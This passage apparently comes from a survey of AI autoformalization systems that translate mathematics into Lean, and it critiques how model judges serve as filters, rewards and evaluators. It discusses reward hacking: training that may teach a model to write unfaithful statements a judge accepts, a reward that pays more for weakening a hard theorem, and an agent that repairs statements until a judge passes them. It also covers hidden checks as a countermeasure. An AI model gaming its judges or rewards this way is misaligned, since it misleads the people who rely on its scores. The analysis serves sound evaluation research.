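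In *MathForm*, Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used model judges at three points. One judge filtered the 367,000 examples they used to train an 8-billion-parameter model, another provided the reward for reinforcement learning, and a third scored the final model. They tested all three judges on 200 pairs labelled by people. The last column is calculated from their published scores.

| Use | Judge | Precision | Unfaithful pairs accepted |
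|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | QwQ-32B | 83.7% | 17% |
| Reward | gpt-oss-20b | 81.4% | 21% |
| Evaluation | gpt-oss-120b | 87.6% | 13% |

With reinforcement learning, the average share of problems with at least one accepted statement in eight attempts rose from 66.5% to 72.4%. Pu and colleagues conclude that the reward reflects real performance because reward and test score rose together. That is weak evidence, because the two scores come from related models with the same prompt, which may well miss the same errors.

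Two experts also read one random output per problem from each of four systems. On 150 algebra problems, 115 of MathForm's outputs were faithful, compared with 111 for ReForm-32B, its closest competitor. On 100 harder problems the counts were 42 and 41. The automatic evaluation had put MathForm ahead by 9 and 11 percentage points, but it counted the best of eight attempts. MathForm's small lead with the experts came from compiling more often. Among outputs that compiled, 88% of MathForm's and 94% of ReForm's were faithful on the algebra problems, and 78% and 82% on the harder ones. We would expect this pattern if training had taught MathForm to write statements that a judge accepts even when they are unfaithful. But the differences are small, and the experts did not grade the version of MathForm from before reinforcement learning.

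The usual countermeasure is a *hidden check*, whose verdicts never reach the formalizer as a reward, a filter or feedback. ShadowBench, for example, conceals its checking proofs from the systems it tests. A hidden check should also work differently from the visible one, so a larger model with the same prompt is too similar to hide much. Hidden checks also become less reliable with repeated use, because a developer who keeps whichever version of a model scores best on one is gradually fitting the model to that check.

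People can also grade samples from before and after training to see whether the share of wrong statements among the accepted ones has grown. Huang and colleagues did something similar, reviewing 100 outputs from their trained model and 100 from RAutoformalizer, an earlier system. Among the outputs that compiled, people accepted 38.8% of their model's and the judge accepted 50.4%. For RAutoformalizer the figures were 25.0% and 37.4%. The judge's acceptance rate was about 12 points too high in both cases, so they saw no sign that their model had learned to exploit it. This is only partly reassuring, because the judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rather than DeepSeek-V3, which had provided the reward, and RAutoformalizer is a different model, not theirs before training.

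### AIProver

Jana and colleagues built AIProver, which translates whole theorems and proofs into Lean. They started with Leanstral-1.5, an open model with 119 billion parameters, and alternated between training it and having a coding agent rewrite the software that gives it tools and instructions. The reward depends on both the proof and the theorem.

| | Theorem unrelated to the reference | Implication proved in one direction | Proved equivalent |
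|---|---|---|---|
| Proof unfinished | 0.15 | 0.325 | 0.50 |
| Proof complete | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 to 1 |

An output that doesn't compile earns at most 0.05. The comparison with the reference uses BEq+ but rejects most matches in which Lean can prove either statement on its own, a safeguard similar to SemantEq-Eval's relevance audit. The safeguard should also stop version C. But a complete proof of a theorem that is too weak earns 0.60, while the correct theorem with a gap in its proof earns 0.50, so the model can earn more by weakening a theorem that is hard to prove.

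The system's training data also show how a filter can fail. Theorems from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, had no Lean references, so a model judge compared the translations with the English text. It accepted 10 of 70 statements whose entire conclusion was `True`. A separate program marked 4,517 of 9,374 compiled translations as degenerate, leaving 4,857 unmarked. The released set contains 6,799 translations, so unless the counts are wrong, it includes more than 1,900 that the program had marked.

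The final evaluation covers 771 theorems, 700 of them from Mizar, and uses different checks from the reward. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each compare the Lean theorem directly with the Mizar original, and each also translates it into English and compares the translation with the source. All four verdicts must be favourable. The direct comparison is meant to catch errors such as a changed quantifier in a statement that reads naturally, and the English translation to catch errors such as a mistranslated definition in a statement that copies the structure of the original.

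A theorem counted as solved if one of four attempts passed with a complete proof. AIProver solved 36.7%, up from 15.7% for the same model before training and software changes. Combined with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it solved 79.8%, while Claude Code alone solved 41.9%. An attempt cost about $0.32 without Claude Code and $1.55 with it.

The ranking is more believable than the percentages, because the same judges evaluated every system. The back-translation was not blind, since the judge was given the source along with the Lean theorem. Claude Opus 4.8 had also written the English texts for the Mizar theorems, so it was judging translations of its own prose. The result with Claude Code needs particular caution because the coding agent judges each statement itself and repairs it until it passes, so the statements that reach the evaluation have already passed a similar check.

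### Certification by probes

The method in *The Faithfulness Gap* needs no reference. It works in five steps:

1. A program distorts the source in a known way, for instance by dropping a hypothesis or swapping two quantifiers.
2. A language model writes *probes*, short claims that should follow from the source but not from the distorted version, or the reverse.
3. A model translates the probes into Lean.
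4. Lean has 30 seconds per probe to prove or refute that the candidate statement implies it.
5. The weighted share of probes with the expected result becomes a score. The method accepts a statement at 0.93 or above, rejects it below 0.78 and sends the rest to a person.

Mohammad and Sheikh report that the method finds 89.6% of unfaithful statements while rejecting 3% of faithful ones, compared with 63.3% for a model judge at the same rate of false rejection. But the errors in this test come from mechanical changes of the kind that the probes target, so a second test with 384 real translations is better evidence. In that test, the method's agreement with experts, corrected for chance, was 0.77, against 0.58 for a model judge and 0.81 between the two experts. When Mohammad and Sheikh also used the score to choose among four candidates and request corrections, the share of unfaithful output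 fell from 19.4% to 10.3%.

Like an unaudited equivalence proof, the method doesn't distinguish one true statement from another. A probe that follows from a true source is true, and one that doesn't follow is normally false, so with correct probes and a perfect prover, every true candidate would get full marks, including version C. But Mohammad and Sheikh report that the method catches 94% of quantifier errors. Presumably, many of the statements with these errors were false, or Lean could not connect them with the probes within 30 seconds.

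Some of the paper's details are also unreliable. The benchmark's table adds up to 2,132 pairs, not the stated 2,183. The abstract gives 41.2% as the detection rate for type checking, but the results table gives that figure for attempted proof.

One of the case studies contains a mathematical error. The source states that every group homomorphism with trivial kernel is injective, and the Lean version replaces groups with monoids, which need not have inverses. The method accepted the Lean version, and Mohammad and Sheikh describe the change as a matter of convention that no probe can detect. But the monoid version is false, and a single test instance refutes it. The map from the natural numbers under addition to {0, 1} under maximum that sends 0 to 0 and every other number to 1 is a homomorphism with trivial kernel, but it sends both 1 and 2 to 1.
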